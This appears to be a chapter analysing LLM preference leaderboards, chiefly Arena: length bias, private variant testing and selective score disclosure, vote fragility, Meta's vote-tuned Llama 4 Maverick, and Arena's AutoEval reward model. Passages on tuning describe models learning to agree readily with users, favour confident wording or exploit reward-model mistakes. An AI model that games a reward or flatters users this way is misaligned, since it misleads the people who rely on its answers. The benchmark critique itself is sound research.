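Length is harder to test because changing it usually changes the content. In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), practising lawyers compared legal documents that Claude Opus 4.6 had written to different standards of quality. The better document was nearly always longer. The researchers then had the model rewrite only the weaker one, making it longer than the better one by as much as it had been shorter. If the originals had 1,000 and 600 words, the model would rewrite the 600-word one to about 1,400.

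Across 300 repeated comparisons by 12 lawyers, the better document's win rate fell from 70.3% to 43.7%. Yang and colleagues split the original advantage with a simple model in which length contributes L and everything else contributes Q:

before: 0.5 + Q + L = 0.703
after: 0.5 + Q − L = 0.437

Solving these gives 13.3 percentage points for length and 7.0 for everything else, so length accounts for about 66% of the original 20.3-point advantage. The 95% interval is wide, at roughly 43% to 94%. The longer rewrites may also have contained more useful analysis, so the estimate does not isolate bias. Still, the result suggests that expertise does not make readers indifferent to length.

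A fixed-content experiment on formatting would avoid this problem, but it would not show whether the extra votes were a bias. Headings that help a patient find the right dose make the answer better, even though its words are the same. Zilinskas and colleagues suggest recording how long consenting voters look at each answer and how they scroll, which would show whether formatting guides their attention. It would be more informative to test readers' understanding by asking them to find a fact in the answer or spot a planted error. If formatting won votes and also helped readers with these tasks, removing its influence would discard quality. The case for bias would be much stronger if formatting won votes without helping them.

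## Private testing and selective disclosure of scores

Developers have some control over which models appear in a ranking, and none of the rankings discussed so far, raw or adjusted, account for this. A company can enter several unreleased versions of a model, called private variants, in Arena under aliases, see how voters rate each one, and release only the version it prefers. Selective disclosure means publishing only the chosen variant's score. This can raise the published score even when the chosen variant is no better than the rest.

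*The Leaderboard Illusion*, by Singh, Nan and colleagues, argues that a few large companies used private testing far more than anyone else, that most developers did not know they could test privately, and that the resulting scores are too high.

### What the audit found

The study covers 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025, using about 2 million battles. Most of these come from Arena's public records, which leave out battles with private variants. To find the variants, the researchers collected about 5,800 battles from the live site between January and March 2025. They asked the anonymous models who made them, and attributed a variant to a developer if it consistently named that developer.

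They counted 27 private variants from Meta in the run-up to the release of its Llama 4 models, and 10 from Google. Reka, a smaller company, had one, and academic laboratories had none. Another 16 Meta variants appeared in Arena's separate ranking for image understanding, which brings Meta's total to 43. According to the abstract of the version presented at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference, one developer tested 27 variants and then released a model that took second place. (Arena later objected that Meta had not made clear that its ranked model was customised to please voters, in a statement that Willison (2025) quotes.)

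These counts are estimates, because a model can be wrong about who made it. The sampling period also coincided with the Llama 4 launch, so it probably covered Meta's busiest period of testing and may understate testing by companies with no launch that spring. More importantly, the researchers could not see the private variants' scores, so they could show that Meta had many variants to choose from, but not how many points it gained by choosing the best one.

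The evidence of private testing in earlier months is only circumstantial. An experimental Gemini model took first place on 14 November 2024, a new version of ChatGPT-4o overtook it on 20 November, and another experimental Gemini model regained the lead a day later. The researchers doubt that one company could take first place twice in a week without testing several models at once. Their inference seems right, but it doesn't show that Google hid any poor scores.

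Eight of the paper's thirteen authors work at Cohere, which sells chat models and competes on the leaderboard. Another works at the Allen Institute for AI, whose models were among those Arena showed least often, according to the study. The project grew out of a complaint in November 2024, when Cohere staff asked Arena why their Aya Expanse model appeared in so few battles. During those discussions, they learned that some developers were testing several variants privately. The paper discloses this history. Arena also has a commercial interest in the dispute.

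### Why the best of several scores is too high

Suppose a developer submits N identical copies of a model with true strength μ. Each copy meets different voters and prompts, so its measured score is

s = μ + error

where the error averages zero. Any one copy's score is therefore correct on average. But the highest of the N scores can never be lower than the score of, say, the first copy, and it is higher whenever another copy happens to do better. Its average must exceed μ. If the errors are independent and follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, then

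average of the highest score = μ + c × σ

where c is the average of the largest of N draws from a standard normal distribution. It grows slowly, from 0.56 for two copies to 2.00 for 27.

σ shrinks as the number of votes grows. With 3,000 decisive votes against evenly matched opponents, the standard error of the win share is √(0.25/3,000), or 0.91 percentage points. Near a 50% win share, each percentage point is worth about 7 points of Arena Score, so σ is about 6.3 points. The best of 27 identical copies would score about 13 points too high on average. The next table gives the results for other numbers of copies and for 1,000 votes per copy, the minimum Arena requires before it lists a model.

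| Identical copies tested | c | Average gain, 1,000 votes each | Average gain, 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 points | 4 points |
| 4 | 1.03 | 11 points | 7 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 points | 10 points |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 points | 13 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 points | 14 points |

Most of the benefit comes from the first few copies. Going from 10 copies to 50 adds only four points at 3,000 votes, so a developer does not need 27 variants to benefit from luck. The gains are small compared with the range of scores across the whole leaderboard but large near the top, where seven points separated first place from second in November 2026.

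Real variants are not identical, and genuine differences between them increase the gain. Let τ be the standard deviation of the variants' true strengths. Measured scores then vary by √(σ² + τ²), and the average gain is c times that amount. The share of the gain that reflects true strength is

τ² / (σ² + τ²)

If τ is 15 points, the best of 27 variants with 3,000 votes each would score about 33 points above the variants' average. About 28 of those points would be a real advantage with Arena's voters, and the other 5 would be luck.

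### How large the gain is in practice

*The Leaderboard Illusion* reports two incompatible results for a simulation of this effect. A summary box gives a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants, while the main text gives about 50 points from 20. More variants should bring a larger gain, so the two figures can't both describe the same simulation. The NeurIPS abstract and the conference slides give no figure.

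The 100-point figure may be left over from an earlier draft. In a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, Arena criticised a version of the simulation that drew scores from a normal distribution without simulating battles. The paper now describes simulating battles and estimating scores from them with the Bradley–Terry model, and the smaller figure appears beside that description.

Both figures depend on how much the variants differ. By the formula above, gaining 50 points from 20 variants requires their scores to have a standard deviation of about 27 points, more than four times the noise at 3,000 votes. Gaining 100 points from 10 variants requires a standard deviation of about 65. The simulation can't show how much Meta's or Google's variants differed, so neither figure is an estimate of what those companies gained.

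Another simulation in the paper compares two families of models, A and B, where A is weaker on average. The developer of A tests several variants and publishes the best, while the developer of B submits a single model, and A ends up ahead. This can happen if the families are close in strength, but if the gap is wide enough, no realistic number of variants would put A ahead.

The researchers also tested private variants on Arena itself. They submitted the same version of Cohere's Aya Vision 8B twice, without telling Arena that the entries were identical, and then submitted two different versions of Aya Vision 32B.

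| Models submitted | Lower score | Higher score | Gap | Other models ranked between them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aya Vision 8B, identical copies | 1052 | 1069 | 17 | 4 |
| Aya Vision 32B, different versions | 1059 | 1097 | 38 | 9 |

The scores of the identical copies have margins of error of about 20 points in each direction, so their intervals overlap widely. If these are the usual 95% intervals, chance would produce a gap of 17 points or more in over a quarter of such tests. A developer who published only the higher score would still have moved past four models without improving its own model.

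The gap between the two 32B versions is harder to attribute to chance. Their intervals barely overlap, and two equally strong models would score that far apart only about 3% of the time. However, the paper describes the two scores as "extreme ends", so the typical gap may have been smaller. Two candidates from the final stage of development can plausibly differ by tens of points with voters, but a single pair doesn't show that they usually do.

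### Arena's reply

Arena rejected the charge, saying that any boost from luck is small and disappears as new votes arrive, that helping a developer find its best model is good, and that private testing is open to everyone.

Arena is largely right about the size of the boost from luck. Its simulation, which started from real Arena data, showed a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each. The table above gives 14 for the same case, and both figures are far below 100. However, Arena's note assumes at least 3,000 votes per model, while its rules allow it to list a model after 1,000. With 1,000 votes each, the gain from 50 copies is about 25 points.

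Fresh votes do reduce the bias, because they come from voters who played no part in the selection. How quickly depends on whether Arena keeps the old votes. If a score combines n votes from before the selection with m votes from after it, roughly

n / (n + m)

of the original bias remains. With 3,000 old votes and 2,000 fresh ones, 60% remains, so a 13-point boost falls to about 8 points. It takes 27,000 fresh votes to bring it near one point. If Arena discarded the old votes instead, the bias would vanish immediately, at the cost of a noisier score at first.

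Launch announcements come before most of those votes are cast. A company can advertise a first-place ranking on release day, and few readers will check whether the model still holds it a month later.

Arena also pointed out that the identical copies' scores had overlapping intervals, and complained that the researchers had left the intervals out. The current version of the paper includes them. The overlap shows that Arena measured the two copies consistently, within its stated precision. It doesn't refute the charge about selective disclosure, because selective disclosure exploits that imprecision.

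The claim that testing is open to all developers is partly convincing. Arena said it had published its policy on unreleased models in March 2024, and that since January 2025 it had helped Cohere test nine models before release, two to three times as many as OpenAI or xAI. The nine include image-understanding models, whereas *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports four Cohere variants for its own experiments. Cohere evidently had access to testing. But in the same reply, Arena promised that a future version of the policy would "explicitly state" that every developer may test multiple variants. Even if this was already allowed, a smaller developer could have read the policy without learning of it.

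Laboratories would also use private testing unequally even if they all had the same permission. Training and running 27 versions of a model takes people and computing power, and an academic laboratory is unlikely to have enough of either. Arena says that large laboratories submit more models because they build more of them. This is a fair explanation of the counts, but the published scores are still not comparable, because the best of 27 attempts benefits more from luck than a single attempt does.

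### Choosing by votes can mean choosing style

Arena's best argument applies when one variant really is better than the others. A developer should release that variant, and *Feedback on Figure 7* calls helping with that choice "part of a benchmark's job". Fresh votes will not remove the variant's advantage, because it really does win more battles.

But a variant can win more battles because of its presentation. In the earlier example, the best of 27 variants has a lasting advantage of 28 points. If style accounts for 80% of the variance in the variants' true strengths, substance accounts for the other 20%, and the two are independent, then about 22 of those points come from style and 6 from substance. All 28 points would persist in fresh votes, because the new voters have the same tastes as the old ones.

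The 80% is invented for the example, since no public data show how the answers of Meta's or Google's private variants differed. Still, there is some reason to think style matters. *The Leaderboard Illusion* describes how a developer typically ends a project with several candidates that perform about equally well overall but had different final training. A clear lead in Arena can then decide which one the developer chooses. If the candidates are about equally capable, length, layout or tone has more influence on which one voters prefer.

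Style control should remove some of this advantage, but only the part that comes from length and formatting. A developer that selects variants by adjusted score gains nothing from length itself, but may still gain from confident wording or readiness to agree with the user. Selection could therefore shift models towards traits the adjustment misses, without anyone at the company intending it.

*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) draws a stronger conclusion from the same audit, that preference leaderboards measure how persuasive answers are to typical users on typical queries. The audit alone can't support this. Choosing among variants by votes would also favor better reasoning if some variants reasoned better and voters noticed. Whether private testing selects for persuasion or for quality depends on what the variants have in common and what voters can detect.

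### How few votes can decide first place

Luck matters most when the leading models are close together. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025), Huang and colleagues found that they would have to delete only two of 57,477 Arena votes to move first place from GPT-4-0125-preview to GPT-4-1106-preview. Deleting three votes changed which models were in the top five.

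According to The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns*, the leading model lost both votes to much weaker models, ranked 43rd and 45th. A strong language model used to review the two battles flagged both votes as unusual. Tamara Broderick, the study's senior author, suggests that the voters may have misclicked or not paid attention.

Upsets like these have a large effect because each vote in the regression pulls a model's estimated strength up or down by the difference between the result and the predicted chance of winning. If a model has a 95% chance of winning, a win pulls its estimate up by only 0.05 and a loss pulls it down by 0.95, so one loss cancels nineteen such wins.

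Checking every combination of votes would take too long, so the researchers used an approximation to find the most influential votes, then deleted them and recalculated the ranking exactly. They applied the method to several other sets of votes.

| Dataset | Votes deleted to change first place | Total votes |
|---|---|---|
| Arena, human voters | 2 | 57,477 |
| Arena, LLM judges | 9 | 49,938 |
| Vision Arena | 28 | 29,845 |
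| Search Arena | 61 | 24,469 |
| MT-bench | 92 | 3,355 |

MT-bench, which has the most stable ranking, uses 80 carefully written questions with several exchanges each, and expert judges instead of the public. The researchers credit this design for its stability. Its top model may also have had a bigger lead, which would make any ranking harder to overturn. The same method found that 17 of 109,892 games decided which team ranked first in historical NBA data, so the fragility is not unique to chat models or their voters.

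The method looks for the most damaging deletions, whereas losing two votes at random would almost never change the leader. The result shows that the two versions of GPT-4 were practically tied, but not that the ranking as a whole is unreliable. Arena lets models with overlapping intervals share a rank, which should prevent many, though not all, false distinctions of this kind. Huang and colleagues also found cases in which one model held first place alone in a ranking based on such intervals, but no longer did after a small fraction of the votes was deleted.

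In September 2025, Arena began filtering out users with statistically abnormal voting patterns. This should help against people who vote arbitrarily many times, but a single careless vote from an ordinary user would pass the filter. A lead that two votes can overturn is probably much smaller than the gain from testing even a few private variants.

### Who gets the battles, and which models stay

Developers that test private variants get data as well as scores. A developer that connects its model to Arena directly receives every prompt sent to the model. Cohere collected 5.9% of the prompts with one variant in the arena and 19.4% with three. Under LMArena's earlier *Chatbot Arena Policy*, the developer of an unreleased model also received the model's rating and a sample of up to 20% of the votes.

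Arena also shows some developers' public models more often than others. *The Leaderboard Illusion* found that the largest share of a day's battles reached by any one model was 34% for Google and OpenAI, 22% for xAI, 17.9% for Meta and 3.3% for Reka. The study estimates that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data. Each prompt goes to two models, so developers' data can overlap.

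Arena replied that it shows the best models more often, whoever made them, to give visitors a better experience. This is reasonable for a popular website, but it also gives the most feedback to companies already ahead and departs from the founding paper's proposal to favour pairs of models whose results are most uncertain.

Arena also objected that the researchers had put open models' share at 8.8%, when it said the true figure was 40.9%. Most of the gap comes from different definitions of "open". The lower number covers only fully open-source models. The paper separately gives 29.7% to open-weight models, which anyone can download but whose training data or code may be secret. Adding the paper's 8.9% for fully open-source models brings the total to 38.6%, close to Arena's figure.

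Access to prompts is valuable partly because some prompts recur. Of the prompts Cohere received in December 2024, 7.3% reappeared word for word in January, or 9% counting near-duplicates. The study also reports that training on arena data raised a model's scores on a related automatic test, though Arena disputes that the finding applies to human votes.

Arena also retires models from its battles. Its code listed 47 models as retired, but the researchers found that 205 of the 243 models had dropped to almost no share of battles. Retirement was somewhat less common among proprietary models, at about 80%, than among open-weight models (88%) and fully open-source ones (89%).

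A retired model keeps its old score, which can mislead if users' requests change. The share of prompts in languages other than English, for example, rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. A simulation of four models on two kinds of task showed how such a shift could distort a ranking. One model beat another 90% of the time on the first task but only 20% on the second. When the battles shifted towards the second task and one model was retired halfway through, the models ended up in a different order than if none had been retired.

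Retirement can also break the chain of common opponents that the Bradley–Terry model uses to compare models that never faced each other directly. In a second simulation, with seven models, four were misranked because there were too few links between opponents. Both simulations use invented win rates, and the second imposes gaps between opponents that the real leaderboard may not have. They show how retirement could harm the ranking but do not measure how much it has.

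### The rules now in force

*The Leaderboard Illusion* ends with five recommendations, which Cohere repeats on its website. The table compares them with Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*.

| Recommendation | Current rule |
|---|---|
| Publish the score of every variant tested | Arena gives the results for unreleased models to their developers privately |
| Cap private variants, for example at three at a time | Developers may test several, subject to the system's capacity, with no stated cap |
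| Retire equal shares of proprietary, open-weight and open-source models | Arena may retire a model if it is outdated, unavailable or worse value than its rivals, with no quotas |
| Favour the pairs with the most uncertain results | Public models usually have equal chances of selection, with some adjustments |
| List every retired model | Arena keeps a public list |

Arena has adopted the recommendation on listing retired models and moved towards the one on sampling. By April 2026, it had replaced its 2025 rule favouring high-scoring models with a policy of "typically uniform" chances of selection, though exceptions included extra battles for new or leading models. Arena has not accepted the two recommendations aimed most directly at selective disclosure.

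Arena mainly addresses selection bias by labeling scores. In its reply, Arena said it planned to mark a score as "provisional" if the developer had tested more than 10 models in parallel, and to remove the label after 2,000 fresh votes. The rule that took effect in September 2025 uses the word "preliminary" instead. It is stricter than the plan in that it covers every model Arena tested anonymously before release, however few variants there were. But the label stays until Arena has "enough fresh votes", with no number specified.

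The policy also does not specify whether votes from before the release still count once the label comes off. Arena can exclude earlier votes, as it did in July 2026 when it recalculated the scores of Claude Fable 5 in four of its rankings using only votes from 1 July onwards. The changelog does not include a reason for the recalculation.

Other rules aim to ensure that the ranked model is the one the public gets. A developer can have a score published shortly before a model's general release, but it must confirm in writing that the tested and released versions are identical and release the model within two weeks. If the versions differ, Arena removes the model until it can be retested. Earlier versions of the policy also let developers of public models choose a system prompt, the standing instructions that shape a model's tone and layout, but the current policy does not mention this.

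A developer can withdraw an unreleased model from Arena at any time, but it cannot stop the test of a public model once it has started, and Arena publishes the public model's result whatever it is. The policy does not require developers to disclose how many variants they tested, so readers can't tell whether a new model's score came from the only attempt or the best of 27. Publishing the number of variants beside the score would let readers estimate how much luck raised it, even if the other variants' scores stayed private.

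## Tuning models to win votes

Private testing lets a developer pick the best of the variants it has built. Training can go further by changing the model to produce more of what voters have rewarded. Votes don't record why voters preferred a response, so a model trained on them may learn to write longer answers and agree more readily with users, as well as to reason better.

### How votes get into a model

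The most direct way to win votes is to fine-tune a model on arena conversations, which means training it further on example prompts with answers to imitate. These conversations show what arena visitors ask and, through the winning answers, what they like.

Arena's prompts are unusual enough that developers can benefit from tuning models to them. According to *The Leaderboard Illusion*, the site's users lean towards software developers, and a limit of 12,000 characters per prompt kept out long documents. One released set of 33,000 samples contained dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none that mentioned Chaucer. Prompts are also often repeated. Removing duplicates reduced the number of prompts that Cohere received between November 2024 and April 2025 by 20% on average, and by 26.5% in March.

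A developer can use this knowledge to tune its models for the arena without training on arena conversations. It can adjust how much code, mathematics or casual chat goes into its training data, or generate artificial examples that resemble arena prompts. A company that does this could still say truthfully that it does not train on arena data.

Another route uses a reward model, which predicts the preferences of people who have not voted. It scores each answer to a prompt, and the Bradley–Terry formula turns the difference between two scores into the predicted chance that one answer beats the other. The developer fits the reward model to recorded votes, then has the chat model write several answers to each prompt and trains it to favour the highest-scoring ones.

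LMArena's researchers ran such an experiment for *Preference Proxy Evaluations*. They tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, with several different reward models and collected 12,190 votes on the resulting models in Chatbot Arena. They wanted to know which tests of a reward model predict how well people will like the chat model it helps to train. Part of their test set contains 81,760 answers to 2,555 prompts, each labeled correct or incorrect. These labels are useful because a reward model can predict votes well and still score some wrong answers above right ones.

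Developers can also select for voters' taste at the end of training. A training run produces a series of saved versions, called checkpoints, and a developer can estimate how each would score in an arena and keep the one with the highest estimate. This works like choosing among private variants, except that the developer relies on predicted scores instead of live votes.

Tuning may change style more than the modest style coefficients in ordinary votes would suggest, because style is easy to change. Suppose that each unit of change in a trait adds w points to a model's predicted score, and that changing the trait by x units takes effort equivalent to (c/2)x² points. The best amount of change is x = w/c, which adds w²/c points. If voters value a unit of better reasoning three times as much as a unit of tidier layout, but reasoning takes nine times as much effort to improve, both add the same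 number of points. If reasoning takes eighteen times as much effort, two-thirds of the gain comes from layout. These numbers are invented, but teaching a model to use headings is certainly easier than teaching it to reason.

### The Llama 4 Maverick case

Meta released two open-weight models, Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick, on the first weekend of April 2025. In its launch post, Meta promoted Maverick with an LMArena score of 1417, which it credited to "an experimental chat version". The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025) reported that this score put Maverick in second place. According to AiNews, Meta said it had "optimized for conversationality" in this version.

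The public could not download that version. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reported that several testers found large differences between Maverick in the arena and elsewhere, even when they used the system prompt Meta recommended. In Interconnects' *Llama 4*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert explained the difference by pointing to the wording of Meta's launch post, which showed that the arena model was a different one. He called the results "fake". The votes were real, but they were little evidence of how people would rate the model Meta was giving to developers.

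By 8 April, Arena had released more than 2,000 of the experimental version's battles. Its answers were longer and more heavily formatted than its rivals', with frequent emoticons, which The Decoder took as a sign that Meta had tuned it for the arena. A Beebom journalist who read the battles for *Meta Under Fire for Manipulating Llama 4 Benchmark* was baffled that voters consistently preferred answers the journalist found too wordy and often wrong. This is one reader's impression, and the article doesn't count the errors or compare these answers with the losing ones.

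Willison reproduced the statement that accompanied the battles. In it, Arena said that Meta had not interpreted Arena's policy as a developer should, and that Meta should have disclosed more clearly that it had customised the experimental version to please voters. Arena promised to update its policies and add the public version of Maverick to the leaderboard. By 12 April that version ranked 32nd.

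Length and formatting, as measured by style control, explain only a small part of the gap between the two versions. With style control on, the experimental version fell from second place to fifth, still far above the other version's 32nd place. Ranks are a crude measure, but the difference is large enough to need another explanation. Style control uses coefficients averaged over all models, which may correct too little for a model with an extreme style. It also doesn't account for tone or emoji, and Arena's sentiment control lowered the experimental version's rank as well. Alternatively, the experimental version may have been better at conversation in ways a careful reader would also value. Blind comparisons of the two versions on the same prompts, with matched formatting, would help separate these explanations.

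The public version of Llama 4 Maverick was stronger on benchmarks than its 32nd place in the arena suggests. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* ranked it 15th of 101 models at its release, although that list and Arena's contain different models. The Decoder also warned against reading too much into the arena rank, since many models had nearly the same score and the older Qwen 2.5 ranked above Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

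### What Meta said about it

A Meta spokesperson told TechCrunch, in a statement quoted by AiNews, that the company had experimented with a "chat optimized version" that "also performs well on LM Arena". In that quote, the spokesperson did not say how Meta tuned the model or whether winning votes was the aim or a by-product. Meta could have trained on votes, used a reward model, or chosen the most popular of the 27 private variants that researchers later counted.

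Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, blamed the uneven quality that users noticed on services that had not yet set up the new models properly. He also denied that Meta had trained on test sets, saying "we would never do that". Training on a test set means learning the answers to a benchmark's questions, so his denial does not address the accusation of tuning a model to please arena voters, which can be done without seeing any of their prompts.

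Meta did not clearly break a rule. Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that Arena had not specifically forbidden customised models and that Meta had labelled its entry "Experimental". But Meta did not say that the result might not apply to the downloadable model.

Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the *Financial Times* in January 2026 that "results were fudged a little bit," according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. He said the team had used different models for different benchmarks. LeCun was leaving to found his own company and openly criticized Meta's management, so he was not a neutral witness, but his account agrees with what Meta's launch post implied.

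The Decoder wrote that other developers were probably optimising for the arena in similar ways. They all have the same incentive, but the Maverick case is evidence only about Meta.

### An experiment with arena data

The Maverick case cannot show how much arena data helps, because Meta did not publish its training methods. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports a controlled test. The researchers fine-tuned three copies of the 7-billion-parameter base model behind Cohere's Command family, training each on about 166,000 examples (1,300 steps of 128). The copies differed only in the share of examples that came from Arena battles, which was 0%, 30% or 70%. The rest came from Cohere's own collection of instruction-following, multilingual, mathematics and coding examples.

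The researchers then tested the three models on ArenaHard, a benchmark made from difficult prompts that Arena users had submitted. LMSYS (2024) introduced it as a way to keep producing new test questions from live arena data. For each of 500 English prompts, GPT-4o compared the fine-tuned model's answer with one from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The researchers also ran MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge.

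| Share of arena data | Win rate on ArenaHard | Accuracy on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

Arena data more than doubled the win rate, and most of the improvement came from the first 30%. If human voters had produced the same win rates, the model would have gained about 154 Arena Score points from the first step and 50 from the second. With 500 prompts, chance could shift each win rate by about four percentage points in either direction, far too little to explain the total gain.

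The researchers consider this a conservative estimate. They trained only three models, did not search for the best settings, and think that some companies may have five to ten times as much arena data. But the comparison may also overstate the benefit of arena data, because the model trained without it had the training mixture least like the test. A fourth copy, trained on everyday chat from another source, would show whether other varied conversations work nearly as well. Since arena prompts often recur, some test prompts may also have closely resembled prompts in the training data.

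The MMLU results are less informative than the paper's main text implies. The main text describes a slight decline and concludes that the gains are highly specific to the arena. The appendix says that all three models score very similarly, which fits the numbers better, since the model with the most arena data did better than the one with 30% arena data. MMLU accuracy depends mostly on knowledge that a model acquires before fine-tuning, and the test gives no credit for clear explanations, so a model could become much more helpful in conversation and keep the same score. The similar scores show that arena data did not make the model more knowledgeable, but not that the improvement was cosmetic. Tests of coding or instruction following with checkable answers would have been more informative, but MMLU was the only other benchmark the researchers reported.

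### How much of the gain could be style

In this experiment, an LLM judge, GPT-4o, chose the better answers in place of human voters. *The Leaderboard Illusion* defends this substitution by citing a 98.6% correlation between ArenaHard results and human rankings on Arena. That correlation comes from models that already existed, and it may not hold for a model trained on arena data, which might learn habits that the judge favors more than people do.

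Style could in principle account for the whole gain from arena data. In experiments by Hu and colleagues, asking GPT-4 for detailed instead of concise answers raised their win rate by about 50 percentage points, nearly twice that gain, without any training. But the judge and the questions were different, and more detailed answers usually contain more information, so this result is a reason for caution but can't be used to estimate how much of the gain came from style.

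Arena data could also have improved the answers' substance. The 500 prompts are demanding requests from real users, and a model trained on similar requests should be better at fulfilling them. The paper reports no results adjusted for length or formatting. The researchers could measure how much of the gain remains by having the judge compare the same answers without markdown and by applying AlpacaEval's length correction. They could also put the three models in the arena and collect human votes, which would address Arena's objection that the result does not apply to its leaderboard.

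### AutoEval

In July 2026, Arena introduced its own system for predicting votes. Arena's *AutoEval scores* explains that the system can rank a new model in under an hour, before enough people have voted on it. Arena trained a reward model on millions of votes and uses it as follows:

1. It samples real prompts from live battles, together with the pairs of answers.
2. The new model answers the same prompts, and its answers replace one side of each pair.
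3. The reward model scores both answers and turns the difference into a fraction of a vote. A difference of 0.5, for example, counts as 62% of a win.
4. Arena combines these predicted votes with human votes on other models and calculates an Arena Score in the usual way.

To test the system, Arena trained a reward model on data up to the end of April 2026 and predicted the scores of models released later. The predicted and live rankings correlated above 0.98, and most predicted scores fell well within the live scores' margins of error. Across more than 40 models, AutoEval picked the stronger of two models more than 90% of the time when their scores were over 10 points apart, and every time when they were over 15 points apart. These are Arena's own figures, but testing on later models is a sound design because the reward model's training data could not have included their results.

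A correlation above 0.98 can still leave errors large enough to change the ranking near the top. If the tested models' scores had a standard deviation of 50 points, a correlation of 0.98 would leave a typical error of about 10 points, more than the gap between first and second place in November 2026.

Arena says its text reward model predicts human preferences 8–10% more accurately than general-purpose LLM judges such as GPT-5. It explains that the LLM judges struggle to choose on hard prompts, where neither answer is clearly better in every respect. Arena presents the higher accuracy as a better grasp of what people want. But presentation may decide the vote when two answers are about equally good in substance, so a reward model could also gain accuracy by learning voters' taste in layout and tone. Arena could test this by publishing the reward model's accuracy on pairs of answers with similar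 length and formatting.

AutoEval greatly reduces the number of human votes needed to choose checkpoints by their appeal to voters. Testing 27 variants with 3,000 live votes each takes 81,000 votes, whereas AutoEval needs no new ones. Arena recommends using it to shortlist the most promising models from a large pool before a full live test. It should be accurate enough for this. If the variants' true strengths have a standard deviation of 15 points, two chosen at random differ by about 17 points on average, a gap at which AutoEval made no mistakes in Arena's test. However, that test compared finished models, and checkpoints from one training run may be harder to tell apart.

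Arena protects readers mainly by labelling predicted scores "AutoEval" and updating them once enough people have voted. It also says the reward model needs to be kept up to date with recent votes, since users' expectations change. It names no safeguard against developers optimising for the predicted score, such as a limit on how many checkpoints they may submit.

Live votes will reveal when a model has learned to exploit the reward model's mistakes, because voters will not make the same mistakes. But if the reward model has correctly learned that voters favour confident wording, live votes will also favour a more confident checkpoint, as they can when a developer selects among private variants.

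## Whether arena rank tracks usefulness

Tuning a model to win votes makes it more useful only if voters reward what users need. Usefulness can be checked in at least three ways: whether the model's answers are correct, whether it finishes the tasks people give it, and whether people are still satisfied after acting on its answers. Most arena voters choose before they have run the code or sent the letter they asked for, so they are only predicting how useful the answer will be. There is a fair amount of evidence on correctness, less on finished tasks and very little on later satisfaction.

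### The case for counting votes

Arena voters write their own requests, and most are new, so a developer cannot simply teach a model the answers. The votes are also blind, so voters cannot judge a model by its reputation. Chen and colleagues chose Arena's data for their study of rising standards partly for this reason, and partly because a large, changing public had judged the same fixed models for months. Few benchmarks offer anything similar. Even *The Leaderboard Illusion*, which criticizes Arena, describes it as "a critical platform for live, community-driven LLM evaluation".

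Arena's founders also regard preference as worth measuring for its own sake. In slides for a 2024 machine-learning conference, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues called human satisfaction "the ultimate end-to-end metric". In their worked example, a voter rejects one answer for misreading the question and picks the other because it is "Correct, well organized", so they evidently expected people to weigh both content and presentation. LMArena later called human preferences essential to building better AI, and argued that everyone should be able to contribute because these preferences are subjective, diverse and complex.

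Users' preferences are a weaker guide to the quality of a tax answer than of a birthday poem. To test whether users' votes matched more careful judgements, Arena's founders, Chiang and colleagues, had two experts and GPT-4 judge battles that users had already voted on. The table shows how often each pair of judges agreed in two sets of battles, one involving Llama-2-13B and the other GPT-3.5-Turbo.

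| Judges | Llama-2-13B battles | GPT-3.5-Turbo battles |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd and expert 1 | 72.8% | 73.8% |
| Crowd and expert 2 | 77.8% | 83.1% |
| Expert 1 and expert 2 | 89.8% | 79.4% |
| Crowd and GPT-4 | 75.6% | 75.6% |

The founding paper reports that crowd voters agreed with experts 5 to 10 percentage points less often than experts agreed with each other, and attributes the gap mostly to voters who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors. The gap averages about one point in the GPT-3.5-Turbo battles, where the second expert agreed with the crowd more often than with the first expert, but is more than 14 points in the Llama battles.

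Raw agreement also makes judges look more reliable than they are when one model is much better than the other. If two people each picked the stronger model in 80% of battles but otherwise chose at random, they would agree 68% of the time without noticing the same things in the answers. The test is good evidence that the crowd of 2023 could tell strong models from weak ones, but weaker evidence that a crowd can rank today's leaders, whose answers are closer in quality and whose mistakes are probably harder to spot.

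### Whether voters catch errors

In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2025) had crowdworkers, experts and language models compare machine-written answers that contained deliberate flaws, then calculated Elo ratings from the comparisons. Answers with factual errors received higher ratings than answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes.

The preprint *Style Over Substance* (2023) reports that crowdworkers did not check facts consistently, while experts were more diligent but still imperfect. Both groups were often undecided, which kept the ratings close to the starting value of 1,000. The crowdworkers also favoured whichever answer came first. Their ratings therefore reflect difficulty telling good answers from bad more than a preference for errors.

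Wu and Aji tried to fix this by having judges rate several qualities, including accuracy, separately instead of giving one overall verdict. The language models then judged accuracy considerably better, but the crowdworkers did not improve significantly. This suggests that the crowdworkers missed many of the errors, since a separate question about accuracy should have helped if they had noticed the errors and merely cared more about length.

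Arena voters sometimes know the subject they ask about, so they may judge accuracy better than crowdworkers who are given someone else's questions. In the Arena votes that Findeis and colleagues analysed, the answer that Gemini rated more factually correct won about 68% of the time, so arena voters seem to reward accuracy, though far from reliably.

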